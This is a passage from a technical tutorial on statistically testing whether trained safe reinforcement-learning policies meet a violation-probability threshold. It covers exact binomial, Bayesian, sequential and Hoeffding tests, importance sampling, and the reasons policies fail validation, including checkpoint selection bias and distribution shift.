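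When two neighbouring thresholds produce different routes, the designer can test values between them to find where the switch happens. In the example, the robot should switch from route B to route C when δ falls below 0.08, B's measured violation rate. If it already takes C at 0.09, it is being more cautious than δ requires because of a safety margin, a conservative surrogate constraint or poor training. If it still takes B at 0.07, training is not enforcing the constraint.

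## Testing a trained policy against its threshold

After a threshold sweep, the designer should have one policy to validate. A tester runs that policy many times and uses the number of failures to decide whether it meets the threshold.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy. The network's parameters, any safety filter, the way the policy draws random actions and any running averages that rescale its inputs must stay as they will be in use.
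2. Write down δ, the confidence level and the test conditions, which include the unsafe event, the episode length, the starting states and the noise.
3. Choose the number of episodes and the largest number of failures that will pass.
4. Run fresh episodes, which had no part in training the policy or selecting it.
5. Count the failures. Decide beforehand how to count episodes that end early because of a software fault.
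6. Accept the policy, reject it, or report the result as unresolved.

The usual statistics assume that the episodes are independent. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) therefore reset the simulator before every episode in *CORE-RL* and draw a new starting state and new noise. If a tester instead ran 100 episodes on each of ten random floor layouts, episodes on the same layout would tend to have similar outcomes, so the 1,000 results would contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

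### Tests that allow no failures

The simplest test accepts a policy only if it never fails. A policy with a violation probability of δ passes n episodes with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

$$
(1-\delta)^n\le 0.05
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)} .
$$

| δ | Episodes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
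| 0.001 | 2,995 |

The number is roughly 3/δ, so making the threshold ten times stricter requires about ten times as many episodes.

With δ = 0.01, a test that requires 299 episodes without a failure often rejects policies that meet the threshold. A policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes has only a 22% chance of passing. A test of 1,049 episodes that allows up to five failures has the same 95% confidence and accepts this policy 57% of the time.

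### The exact binomial test

If a policy's violation probability is exactly δ, the number of failures in n independent episodes has a binomial distribution. Let ζ be one minus the confidence level, so that ζ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. The tester may accept a policy with k failures if

$$
\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{n-i}\ \le\ \zeta .
$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a policy exactly at the threshold would fail at most k times. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 4.4% when k = 38 and 6.0% when k = 39, so a policy can fail at most 38 times and still pass.

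A policy with a 5% violation probability would have 63 or more failures only 3.9% of the time, so 63 failures are enough to reject the tested policy at 95% confidence. A count from 39 to 62 doesn't settle the question either way.

| True violation probability | Accepted | Unresolved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 4% | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| 5% | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| 7% | 0% | 18% | 82% |

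The policies with violation rates of 3%, 4% and 5% all meet the constraint, but only the 3% policy is likely to pass the test. Giving the 4% policy a 95% chance of passing would take about 4,600 episodes, compared with just over 1,000 for the 3% policy. Training with a margin below δ can therefore greatly reduce the number of test episodes needed.

The tester can also report an upper bound on the violation probability. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the value of δ at which the sum above equals ζ. It is 4.95% for 38 failures in 1,000 episodes and just over 5% for 39. Accepting a policy when this bound is at most the threshold δ is the same test as before.

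Approximate bounds can be too low when failures are rare. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution gives an upper bound of zero after 50 episodes without a failure, while the exact bound is 5.8%. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers the exact method to the Wilson interval, a better approximation that can still be too narrow near 0 or 1. The exact method guarantees coverage but gives wider intervals.

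GS and colleagues used the exact bound to test 12 policies, trained by four algorithms on three simulated tasks, running each one for 10,000 episodes. An episode counted as a failure if the policy did not complete the task or exceeded its safety budget. With the failure rate limited to 5%, only two policies passed.

One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, which exceeded the threshold. With a single test at 90% confidence, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of observation and action noise, and they wanted 90% confidence in all nine results together. They divided the 10% chance of error among the nine tests, which raised the confidence required in each to about 98.9%.

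### Bayesian verification

Belzner and Wirsing's test doesn't fix the number of episodes in advance. It uses the same uniform starting belief and confidence c as their training method, but counts only episodes of the frozen policy. After s safe and v unsafe episodes, the belief about the safety probability p is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, whose density is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᵛ. The confidence c is the probability under this distribution that p is above 1 − δ.

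With a uniform prior, 149 safe episodes and 3 unsafe ones give a Beta(150, 4) distribution for the probability that an episode is safe. About 95.1% of this distribution lies above 0.95, so the policy passes for δ = 0.05 at 95% confidence. Under the exact binomial test, the policy would need 150 safe episodes to pass with three failures. In general, using the uniform prior has the same effect on the acceptance calculation as adding one safe episode to the data.

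The test recalculates c after every episode. It stops and accepts the policy once c reaches the required confidence, or stops and rejects it once 1 − c does. Belzner and Wirsing required safety levels of 85% and 90% at 98% confidence in their two tasks, and stopped each test after at most 1,000 episodes. Clear cases can finish much sooner. For example, with δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the test accepts a policy if its first 58 episodes are all safe.

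The starting belief can make the test reject too quickly. If the tester assumes all safety probabilities are equally likely, the policy starts with only a 5% chance of meeting δ = 0.05. At 95% confidence, a failure in any of the first six episodes is enough to reject it. A policy with a true violation probability of 1% would be rejected within six episodes about 6% of the time. The tester could avoid this by setting a minimum number of episodes before any rejection.

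### Checking the results repeatedly

Suppose a tester uses the exact binomial test with δ = 0.05 but checks the results several times, stopping as soon as the policy passes:

| Episodes so far | Failures allowed | Chance that a 5% policy has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Each check on its own has 95% confidence, but a policy at or very slightly above the threshold gets five chances to pass. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantees if the data determine when to stop.

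The stopping rule in Bayesian verification has a similar problem. Belzner and Wirsing aim to keep the false acceptance rate at or below one minus the required confidence. With δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, that limit is 5%, but a policy with a violation probability just above 5% has about a 7.5% chance of passing within 92 episodes. If the safety probabilities of the tester's policies were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however, at least 95% of the accepted policies would meet the constraint.

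A tester who plans five checks can run each at 99% confidence, which limits the total chance of a false acceptance to 5%. For an unlimited number of checks, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) recommends e-processes. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains them as a series of bets against the claim the tester hopes to disprove, here that the violation probability is at least δ.

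For δ = 0.05, the tester could start with 1 unit of money and bet as if the true violation probability were 2%. A safe episode multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.03, and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If the true probability is 5% or more, the tester doesn't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every episode and accept the policy when the money reaches 20. Without failures, this takes 97 episodes, compared with 59 for a test whose length is fixed in advance. Each failure cancels the gains from about 29 safe episodes.

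### A test with a fixed margin

The policy gradient algorithm by Lu and Yi ends with a test on fresh trajectories. If q̂ is the observed violation rate and ρ is the margin, it accepts the policy when

$$
\hat q+\frac{\rho}{2}\ \le\ \delta,
\qquad\text{using}\qquad
M=\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(2m/\zeta)}{\rho^2}\right\rceil
$$

trajectories for each of m constraints. Otherwise it returns "unresolved". With one constraint, ζ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, it needs 18,445 trajectories. For δ = 0.05, the policy passes if at most 4% of them are violations.

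The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is far from its mean. With M trajectories, the observed violation rate is within ρ/2 of the true rate with probability at least 95%. When it is that close, any policy that passes the test meets the constraint, and any policy with a true rate of at most δ − ρ passes. In the example, a policy with a true rate of 3% has at least a 95% chance of passing.

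With the exact binomial test, the same policy has a 94% chance of passing after 1,000 episodes. Hoeffding's inequality requires more episodes because it must also hold for an event that happens half the time, which has the highest variance, 0.25. At violation probabilities of 3% to 5%, the variance is only 0.03 to 0.05. The number of episodes also rises because the inequality bounds large errors more loosely and because Lu and Yi apply it to errors in both directions.

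*Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) gives a short proof that the exact bound is never worse. Let p̄ be the exact upper bound after k failures in n episodes, and let a = p̄ − k/n be its distance from the observed rate. By definition, a policy with violation probability p̄ has k failures or fewer with probability ζ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the same probability, so

$$
\zeta\le e^{-2na^2}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
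a\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\zeta)}{2n}} .
$$

The right-hand side is the distance that Hoeffding's inequality gives. With 38 failures in 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's upper bound is 7.7%, compared with 4.95% for the exact bound.

Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for quantities other than failure counts, although the bound can be very loose. GS and colleagues used it to bound average rewards. One of their policies averaged a reward of 26.45 over 10,000 episodes, but the lower bound on its true average was −273.54. A gap this large implies that they assumed episode rewards could vary over a range of about 20,000.

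Lu and Yi tried their test on the artificial bad-state problem described earlier, using δ = 0.13 and ρ = 0.0035. The test needed 602,267 trajectories. The observed violation rate was 0.126168, and adding ρ/2 gave 0.127918, so the policy passed. Its true violation probability was 0.12601. The exact binomial test would have needed about 76,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of accepting this policy.

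### The scenario approach

The tests above assume that the tester uses the sampled episodes only to judge a finished policy. The scenario approach also lets the designer use them to choose something, such as the boundary of a safe region. The designer draws N random scenarios and finds the best solution that satisfies all of them, or all but k. Theory then bounds the probability that this solution will fail to satisfy a new scenario.

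The limit depends on how many parameters the designer could adjust, because a flexible solution can fit the sampled scenarios without working on new ones. For a convex problem with d parameters, the violation probability is at most δ with confidence 1 − ζ if

$$
\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{N-i}\ \le\ \zeta .
$$

With d = 1 and k = 0, the theorem gives the test that allows no failures, which needs 59 episodes for δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence. With ten parameters (d = 10), 311 episodes are needed. A neural network can have many thousands of parameters, and training it is not a convex problem, so the theorem is not practical for the policy itself.

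Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, apply the approach to a simpler function instead. They first train a policy with PPO and train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and can generate images from such lists. They then run the policy, label each trajectory safe or unsafe, and fit two linear boundaries in the compressed space. The inner boundary encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the outer boundary encloses a generous one.

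States between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". In a second phase, the policy trains on episodes likely to pass through these states. Prashant and Easwaran then calculate new lower and upper bounds on the policy's violation probability.

They tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. According to the longer version of the paper, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, the bounds used 1,000 trajectories and a confidence level of 99.9%:

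| Training | Ant: bounds | CartPole: bounds |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Second phase, their method | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Second phase, ordinary PPO | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Second phase, curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

Their method had the narrowest bounds of the seven they compared, and its average reward was close to the best. But even after the second phase, both policies' upper bounds were above 0.10, so neither policy could be accepted at δ = 0.10.

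The bounds themselves are also doubtful. They come from a simplified version of the theorem,

$$
\frac{1}{N}\left(k+d-1+\sqrt{2(k+d-1)\ln\frac{1}{\zeta}}\right).
$$

With one parameter and no violations, the simplified formula gives a bound of zero for any number of trajectories. In the same case, the full theorem gives about 0.7% for 1,000 trajectories at 99.9% confidence. The simplified formula also omits the theorem's first factor, which can be very large when there are many violations and parameters.

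A tester can check whether a frozen policy meets δ by counting unsafe trajectories, without using the boundaries. If 100 of 1,000 trajectories are unsafe, the exact binomial test gives an upper bound of about 13% on the probability of an unsafe trajectory, at 99.9% confidence. The boundaries show where the policy is likely to be unsafe, and therefore where it needs more training.

### Very rare failures

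For δ = 0.000001, even a test without any failures would take about 3 million episodes. Importance sampling can reduce this number in simulation by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the normal probability of the conditions x in an episode and q(x) is their probability in the test, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

$$
\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i,
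\qquad
F_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if episode } i \text{ fails},\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the warehouse robot meets an oil patch in 1 of 1,000 episodes and crashes in 10% of those, but never crashes otherwise. Its violation probability is 0.0001, so 1,000 ordinary episodes have about a 10% chance of containing a crash. If the tester puts an oil patch in half of the 1,000 episodes, there will be about 50 crashes. Each crash is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability.

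The main risk is that the tester makes the wrong conditions more common and misses another cause of failure. Suppose the robot also crashes in 1 of 1,000 episodes without oil, which raises its true violation probability to about 0.0011. If the tester puts oil in 99.9% of the episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes will include only about one without oil. The test will almost always contain no oil-free crashes and give an estimate near 0.0001, about one-eleventh of the true value. In the rare test that does include an oil-free crash, that crash's weight of 999 will raise the estimate to about 1.

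*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It can also affect methods that search for the dangerous conditions automatically. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a test problem had three separate failure regions. One adaptive method missed the third, so its estimate of the failure probability was biased.

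In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) reduce the risk by drawing only a fraction α of the test conditions from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the usual distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). Weighted failures no longer follow a binomial distribution, so Dietrich and colleagues derive a different upper bound that uses the observed variance and the largest possible weight.

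One test of this method used a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, with α = 0.15 and a million simulations. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. At a confidence level of 99.9999%, the method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the exact binomial method. The learned danger zone missed some failures, but the normal samples still covered them. The improvement was small, partly because a failure rate of 1.4% is not very rare.

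Importance sampling can also help engineers find failures to fix, even when they don't need an exact probability. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two such search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found rare failures where ordinary random testing had found none, and grouping similar failures helped trace them to specific flaws in the truck's perception system.

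## Why a policy can fail validation in the environment it was trained in

Suppose the warehouse robot trains with δ = 0.05 and the training log ends at a 4% violation rate. The designer freezes the policy and runs 1,000 fresh episodes in the same simulator, and the robot violates the constraint in 70 of them. A policy with a true rate of 4% would almost never do so that often. The environment has not changed, so the 4% in the log was not the frozen policy's violation rate.

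### Unsafe or unproven

Seventy failures are enough to reject the policy at 95% confidence, so it needs retraining. With 45 failures, the result would be unresolved. The policy might well meet the constraint and may only need a longer test. If its true failure rate is 4.5%, a new test would need about 20,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of accepting it. The designer should start that test from zero to avoid the problem with repeated checks.

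A policy's observed violation rate can also be below δ without enough evidence that its true rate is. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained policies to plan simulated air strikes and tested each policy on 200 fresh missions per scenario, against a limit of 5%. One method kept its estimated violation rate within the limit in every case. Ten violations in 200 missions give an estimate of 5%, but the exact upper bound on the true rate is below 5% only if there are at most four violations. A policy with five to ten violations would therefore have an estimated rate within the limit but fail a test based on the upper bound.

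### Records that mix many policies

A training log usually combines episodes from many successive policies. In Belzner and Wirsing's confidence-weighted method, each update runs 20 randomly perturbed copies of the current policy for one episode each and adds the results to a running count. This count includes no episodes from the unperturbed policy, which the designer will eventually use.

Suppose that policies fail in 3% of the first 50,000 training episodes, and that a late change then raises the failure rate to 10%. After 5,000 more episodes, the overall rate is only 3.6%. It would reach 5% after another 15,000 episodes at the higher rate.

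Belzner and Wirsing therefore tested the current policy on up to 1,000 separate episodes after every 1,000 training episodes. In the particle-following task, the confidence from these tests generally rose during training, but Belzner and Wirsing warn that the method can still produce policies that violate the requirement.

A shorter record is more up to date but contains less evidence. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports rewards and costs averaged over the last 50 training episodes, which it describes as standard metrics. Even if all 50 episodes came from one policy and none contained a failure, the upper bound on that policy's violation probability would be 5.8%.

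Combining the results of several finished policies causes a similar problem. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) averages its results over three training runs, with 20 test episodes for each. If all 60 episodes were free of failures, we could say with 95% confidence that the average violation probability of the three policies was below 5%. For any one policy, its 20 episodes would only let us say that the probability was below 13.9%. A designer who will deploy one policy needs a separate bound for it, like the one Bagci and colleagues calculated.

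### Limits met only on average over training

In the warehouse sweep by Arief and colleagues, the contact rate met the intermediate thresholds only on average, because the multiplier kept switching the robot between a risky route and a safe one. The average can meet a threshold even if many of the individual policies violate it.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe this as error cancellation. If vₖ is the violation probability of the policy in episode k, two ways to add up the excess are

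$$
\sum_k (v_k-\delta)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\sum_k \max(0,\,v_k-\delta).
$$

Suppose that 100 policies alternate between violation probabilities of 1% and 9%, with δ = 0.05. The first sum, which adds the signed differences from δ, is zero because each safe policy cancels an unsafe one. The second, which adds only the amounts above δ, is 50 × 0.04 = 2, an average excess of two percentage points per policy. Most guarantees for methods with multipliers limited only the first kind of sum, so they allowed an unsafe policy in every second episode.

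The usual theory does not guarantee that the final policy satisfies the constraint. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the theory applies to a mixture that stores every policy from training and draws one at random, but designers normally use the last policy. Any single policy in the mixture, including the last, may violate the constraint significantly.

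One remedy is to damp the oscillation so that the last policy settles down. Both papers do this by rewarding some randomness in the policy and shrinking the multiplier slightly at each update:

$$
\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\tau)\lambda+\eta(v-\delta)\big).
$$

Here τ controls the amount of shrinkage. The multiplier stops changing when v − δ = τλ, so the policy's violation rate settles slightly above the threshold. In the earlier example, where the violation rate eventually reaches 0.30 − 0.025λ, τ = 0.001 gives a final rate of 6.0% instead of 5%. Setting the threshold to 4% would bring the final rate to 5%. A smaller τ also reduces the gap but weakens the damping. The proofs by Lu and colleagues cover policies stored as tables and a simple class called log-linear policies, but not neural networks in general.

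Another approach is to keep every policy safe during training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the percentage of policies seen during training that were safe, which an average would hide. In its experiments, a method with a multiplier violated the constraint significantly, while two methods that restrict each update stayed safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, all the policies its method runs and the final policy keep expected cost within a limit. This implies a chance constraint only if the cost and its limit are chosen accordingly.

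### Training right up to the limit

If training works perfectly, the policy with the highest return often has a violation probability of exactly δ. It meets the constraint, but a test at 95% confidence will accept it at most 5% of the time. Running more test episodes does not help, because the test must also reject policies that are only slightly worse.

Estimation errors make it likely that training will end with a policy that exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and each update estimates the violation rate from 400 episodes. For a policy with a true rate of exactly 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. If the estimate is 4%, the algorithm uses the apparent slack to raise the return, which could take the true rate to 6%.

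In the MIT doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng (2025) argues that many existing methods violate constraints mainly because they try to maximize performance in every update. These methods often fail near the safety boundary because data are limited and approximations are imperfect. Feng's algorithm gives safety more weight in an update when a violation is likely and otherwise tries to improve the return. It reduced violations by up to 99% compared with leading methods, with similar task performance.

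This explanation does not cover every failed validation. A designer can train cautiously and still choose the wrong policy afterwards.

### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

Designers often save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best test result. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true violation probability of 6%, and the designer tests each on its own 100 episodes. One checkpoint has about a 5.7% chance of showing a rate of 2% or less. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

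$$
1-(1-0.057)^{20}\approx 0.69 .
$$

If 20 checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 6% and each is tested on a separate set of 100 episodes, the lowest observed rate will average about 2.1%, roughly a third of the true rate. Testing many checkpoints also makes a false pass more likely in a formal test. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below δ = 0.05, a policy can fail at most once in 100 episodes. Each of these checkpoints has a 1.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 26%.

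The 95% confidence means that an unsafe policy will pass by luck at most 5% of the time, provided the policy was chosen before the test. When the designer uses the test episodes to choose the checkpoint with the fewest failures, the choice depends partly on luck in those episodes. The results are then no longer a fair sample of that checkpoint's behaviour, even if the simulator ran every episode correctly.

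Choosing between random seeds, network sizes or safety filter limits has the same effect. So does retraining after a failed validation and testing the new policy on the same saved starting states and random slips. After several attempts, the designer may have found a policy that suits those particular episodes.

The simplest remedy is to test the selected policy on new episodes. The designer can also test all 20 checkpoints at 99.75% confidence each and choose any that passes. This limits the total chance of a false acceptance to 5%, but each checkpoint must complete 117 episodes without a failure, compared with 59 for a single policy at 95% confidence.

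The policy gradient algorithm by Lu and Yi picks one of the policies from training at random rather than by test results, because its theory describes their average quality. It then validates that policy on fresh trajectories. Their other algorithm also avoids selection bias, because its confidence statement covers the estimated transition probabilities and therefore every candidate policy at once.

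### Measuring the wrong quantity

A constraint can appear to hold during training because the algorithm measures something other than the violation probability. One possible reason is that the critic underestimates safety costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why critics tend to do this. As with safety filters, the actions that look safest are often those whose risk the critic has underestimated, and training favours them when the policy is over its limit.

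Suppose four moves each have a true risk of 0.05, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low. The lowest of the four estimates is 0.03 unless all four are too high, so it averages 0.0325. The critic's next update passes this low value back to earlier states, where the risk can be underestimated again in the same way.

Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates from the critics in two standard algorithms with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost. To correct this, the researchers add an artificial cost to states that resemble earlier unsafe ones, and reduce it if the critic starts to overestimate.

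This comparison uses discounted costs on both sides, so it measures the critic's error separately from the effect of discounting. A designer can measure the effect of discounting by adding the undiscounted violation rate from the same episodes. For example, if the critic predicts a risk of 2%, the discounted failures average 3%, and 7% of episodes fail, then the critic accounts for one percentage point of the five-point gap and discounting for the other four, so correcting only the critic would leave most of the gap.

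A policy can also satisfy a surrogate constraint and still violate the chance constraint. In the earlier damage example, policy A averaged €6 of damage per episode but exceeded its €20 budget in 20% of episodes.

Experiments by Tetteh and Fleming show that training can also fail to keep a policy within its cost budget. On one navigation task, they took three algorithms with high returns and tested their final policies on fresh episodes. The average costs were 47 to 52, about twice the budget of 25. Training used discounted targets for the value functions, while the tests summed undiscounted costs, but the experiment does not show how much of the excess this difference caused.

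Exploration noise is another difference between training and testing. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) describes the fairly common practice of adding random noise to a policy during training and switching it off for deployment. Reducing the noise brings the training objective closer to that of the deployed policy, but learning then requires more data.

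In the earlier example of a robot passing a wall, the position error had a standard deviation of 10 cm. Suppose exploration adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, which raises the total to 11.2 cm. A robot trained with this noise to a collision rate of 5% would pass 18.4 cm from the wall, and its collision rate would fall to 3.3% without the noise. A robot trained to 5% without the noise would pass at 16.4 cm, and its collision rate would rise to 7.1% if exploration were left on during the test.

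Switching off noise is therefore often safer, but not always. In the earlier example, it would stop the robot from mixing routes and make it always take the riskiest one. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* proves that its noise-free policies approach the best policy that meets the constraints, but only under certain conditions on the noise and the learning problem. Bagci and colleagues tested both each policy's recommended plan and plans sampled at random from the policy, which shows any difference between them directly.

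### Finding the cause

A designer whose policy has failed validation can compare the frozen policy with its training record and with other saved policies. Each comparison needs new episodes from the unchanged simulator:

| Comparison | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the training log and rate of the final policy | The final policy fails more often | The log contains too many episodes from older policies |
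| The last ten saved policies, tested separately | Some are far above δ and others far below | Oscillation |
| The last ten saved policies, tested separately | All are close to δ | Training right up to the limit |
| The selected checkpoint on the selection episodes and on new ones | Its rate rises, while the average over all checkpoints stays the same | Selection |
| The critic's prediction and the average discounted failures | The prediction is lower | Critic error |
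| Discounted failures and the plain violation rate | The discounted figure is much lower | Late failures that training mostly ignored |
| The surrogate and its limit | The surrogate is within its limit but the violation rate is above δ | A surrogate that does not imply the constraint |
| The final policy with and without exploration noise | Only the version used in training meets δ | A difference in noise |

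Small differences may be due to chance. At a violation rate of about 5%, the difference between two tests of 1,000 episodes each has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a gap of less than two points is weak evidence for any of these causes.

A policy can fail validation for more than one reason at once. For example, a designer may pick a checkpoint that scored well by chance from a training run that was already oscillating. Comparing the policy with and without noise is a good first check, because it needs no other saved policies and a mismatch there would affect every later comparison. A designer who has used these episodes to decide what to change cannot reuse them to validate the new policy.

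### A margin and two batches of episodes

Training to a stricter threshold and separating selection from validation deals with several of these problems at once. Suppose that the warehouse robot can mix routes A and C from the earlier example, that δ is 0.05, and that the designer trains with a margin of ρ = 0.02. The training threshold is then 3%, and the procedure is:

1. Train ten policies to the 3% threshold and freeze them.
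2. Run 500 episodes with each policy. Among those with an observed violation rate of at most 3%, choose the one with the lowest average cost.
3. Run 1,000 new episodes with the chosen policy and accept it if it fails at most 38 times.

The designer can examine the first batch of episodes in any way, because none of them count in the final test. The second batch is for one policy and one decision. The table shows how the size of the margin affects the result if training hits its target exactly:

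| Margin ρ | Violation probability | Average route cost | Chance of passing with 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32.6 | 4% | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 4% | 33.5 | 41% | About 4,600 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 34.3 | 94% | Just over 1,000 |
| 0.03 | 2% | 35.2 | Over 99% | About 400 |

The 0.02 margin raises the average route cost by about 1.7, or 5%. This increase is the margin times 84, the multiplier at which the two routes are equally good. Halving the margin would lower the average cost by 0.84 per episode but require about 3,600 more test episodes. That is probably worthwhile in a fast simulator, but it may not be with a real robot. If the robot had to use one route in every episode, the margin would not raise the route cost, because route C is the best choice at both the 5% and 3% thresholds.

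Training may also miss its target. If the chosen policy has a true rate of 3.5% instead of 3%, its chance of passing falls from 94% to 73%. Lu and Yi leave room for such errors by training their policy gradient algorithm to δ − 2ρ, although their validation test is designed to accept any policy at or below δ − ρ.

If the policy fails, the designer may retrain it and test it again on new episodes. As with repeated checks, a designer who plans for five attempts should run each test at 99% confidence. The limit then falls from 38 failures to 34, and a policy with a true failure rate of 3% has an 80% chance of passing each test.

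A stricter training limit does not always produce a safe and useful policy. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether tighter constraints could bring the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes within budget. On two tasks with running robots, training with a lower budget achieved this without a collapse in return. On a navigation task with many hazards, none of the 17 policies they compared met this target, and the return fell towards zero as the constraints became stricter.

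Too much caution can also prevent a policy from learning that a useful action is safe. Bagci and colleagues point out that confirming a 5% limit for a cautious plan takes at least 59 trials without a violation, and a learner penalised for approaching risk during training may never complete that many. It can then cancel every mission and have a perfect safety record. The record would be the same if no safe plan existed or if training had failed to find one, so the designer has to check how often the policy completes its task as well as how often it violates the constraint.

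## Why a policy can fail validation when conditions differ from training

Suppose the warehouse robot passes its test, with the frozen policy failing in at most 38 of 1,000 fresh episodes in the training simulator. This result applies only to the maps, people, sensors and floors in that simulator. The violation probability depends on both the policy and the distribution of environments, so the same policy can meet the limit δ = 0.05 in one building and exceed it in another.

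### One policy, two mixes of maps

Suppose that the policy fails in 1% of episodes on common maps and in 30% on a rare type, such as maps with a blind corner beside the picking zone. If a share w of episodes takes place on the rare type, the violation probability is

$$
0.01\,(1-w)+0.30\,w .
$$

If the rare type's share of cases, w, rises from 5% to 20%, the risk rises from 2.45% to 6.8% and the policy breaks the constraint, although neither the policy nor any of the maps has changed. The risk reaches the 5% limit when w is about 13.8%.

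A tester who recorded failures for each type of map can calculate the new risk without running more episodes, unless the new building contains a type that was missing from the test.

A change in the robot's dynamics can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a robot that passes 16.4 cm from a wall hits it in 5% of episodes if its position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm. If a slippery floor raises the standard deviation to 15 cm, a robot following the same path hits the wall in about 14% of episodes.

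*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general bound for such changes. If the risk varies smoothly with the conditions, the new violation probability is at most the old one plus a constant L times the size of the change. In the wall example, an L of 1.8 percentage points per centimetre is large enough and gives a bound of 14% for the slippery floor, very close to the true value. But L can be calculated here only because the formula for the collision probability is known. A designer usually knows neither L nor how different the next building will be. A glass door that the robot's sensors can't detect may also raise the risk abruptly.

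### Trained on one patient, tested on nine others

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured this effect for eight safe learning algorithms in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. The learned policies recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. For each of three forms of diabetes and three age groups, they trained a policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others without further training.

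The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a clinical risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. They also tested a shield, which is a safety filter added after training. The table shows the time in range without the shield, followed by the average gain from adding it:

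| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Change, in points | Gain from the shield, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (constrained policy optimization) | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | +7.8 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | +9.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | +4.0 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | +8.9 |
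| RCPO (reward constrained policy optimization) | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | +6.9 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | +3.5 |

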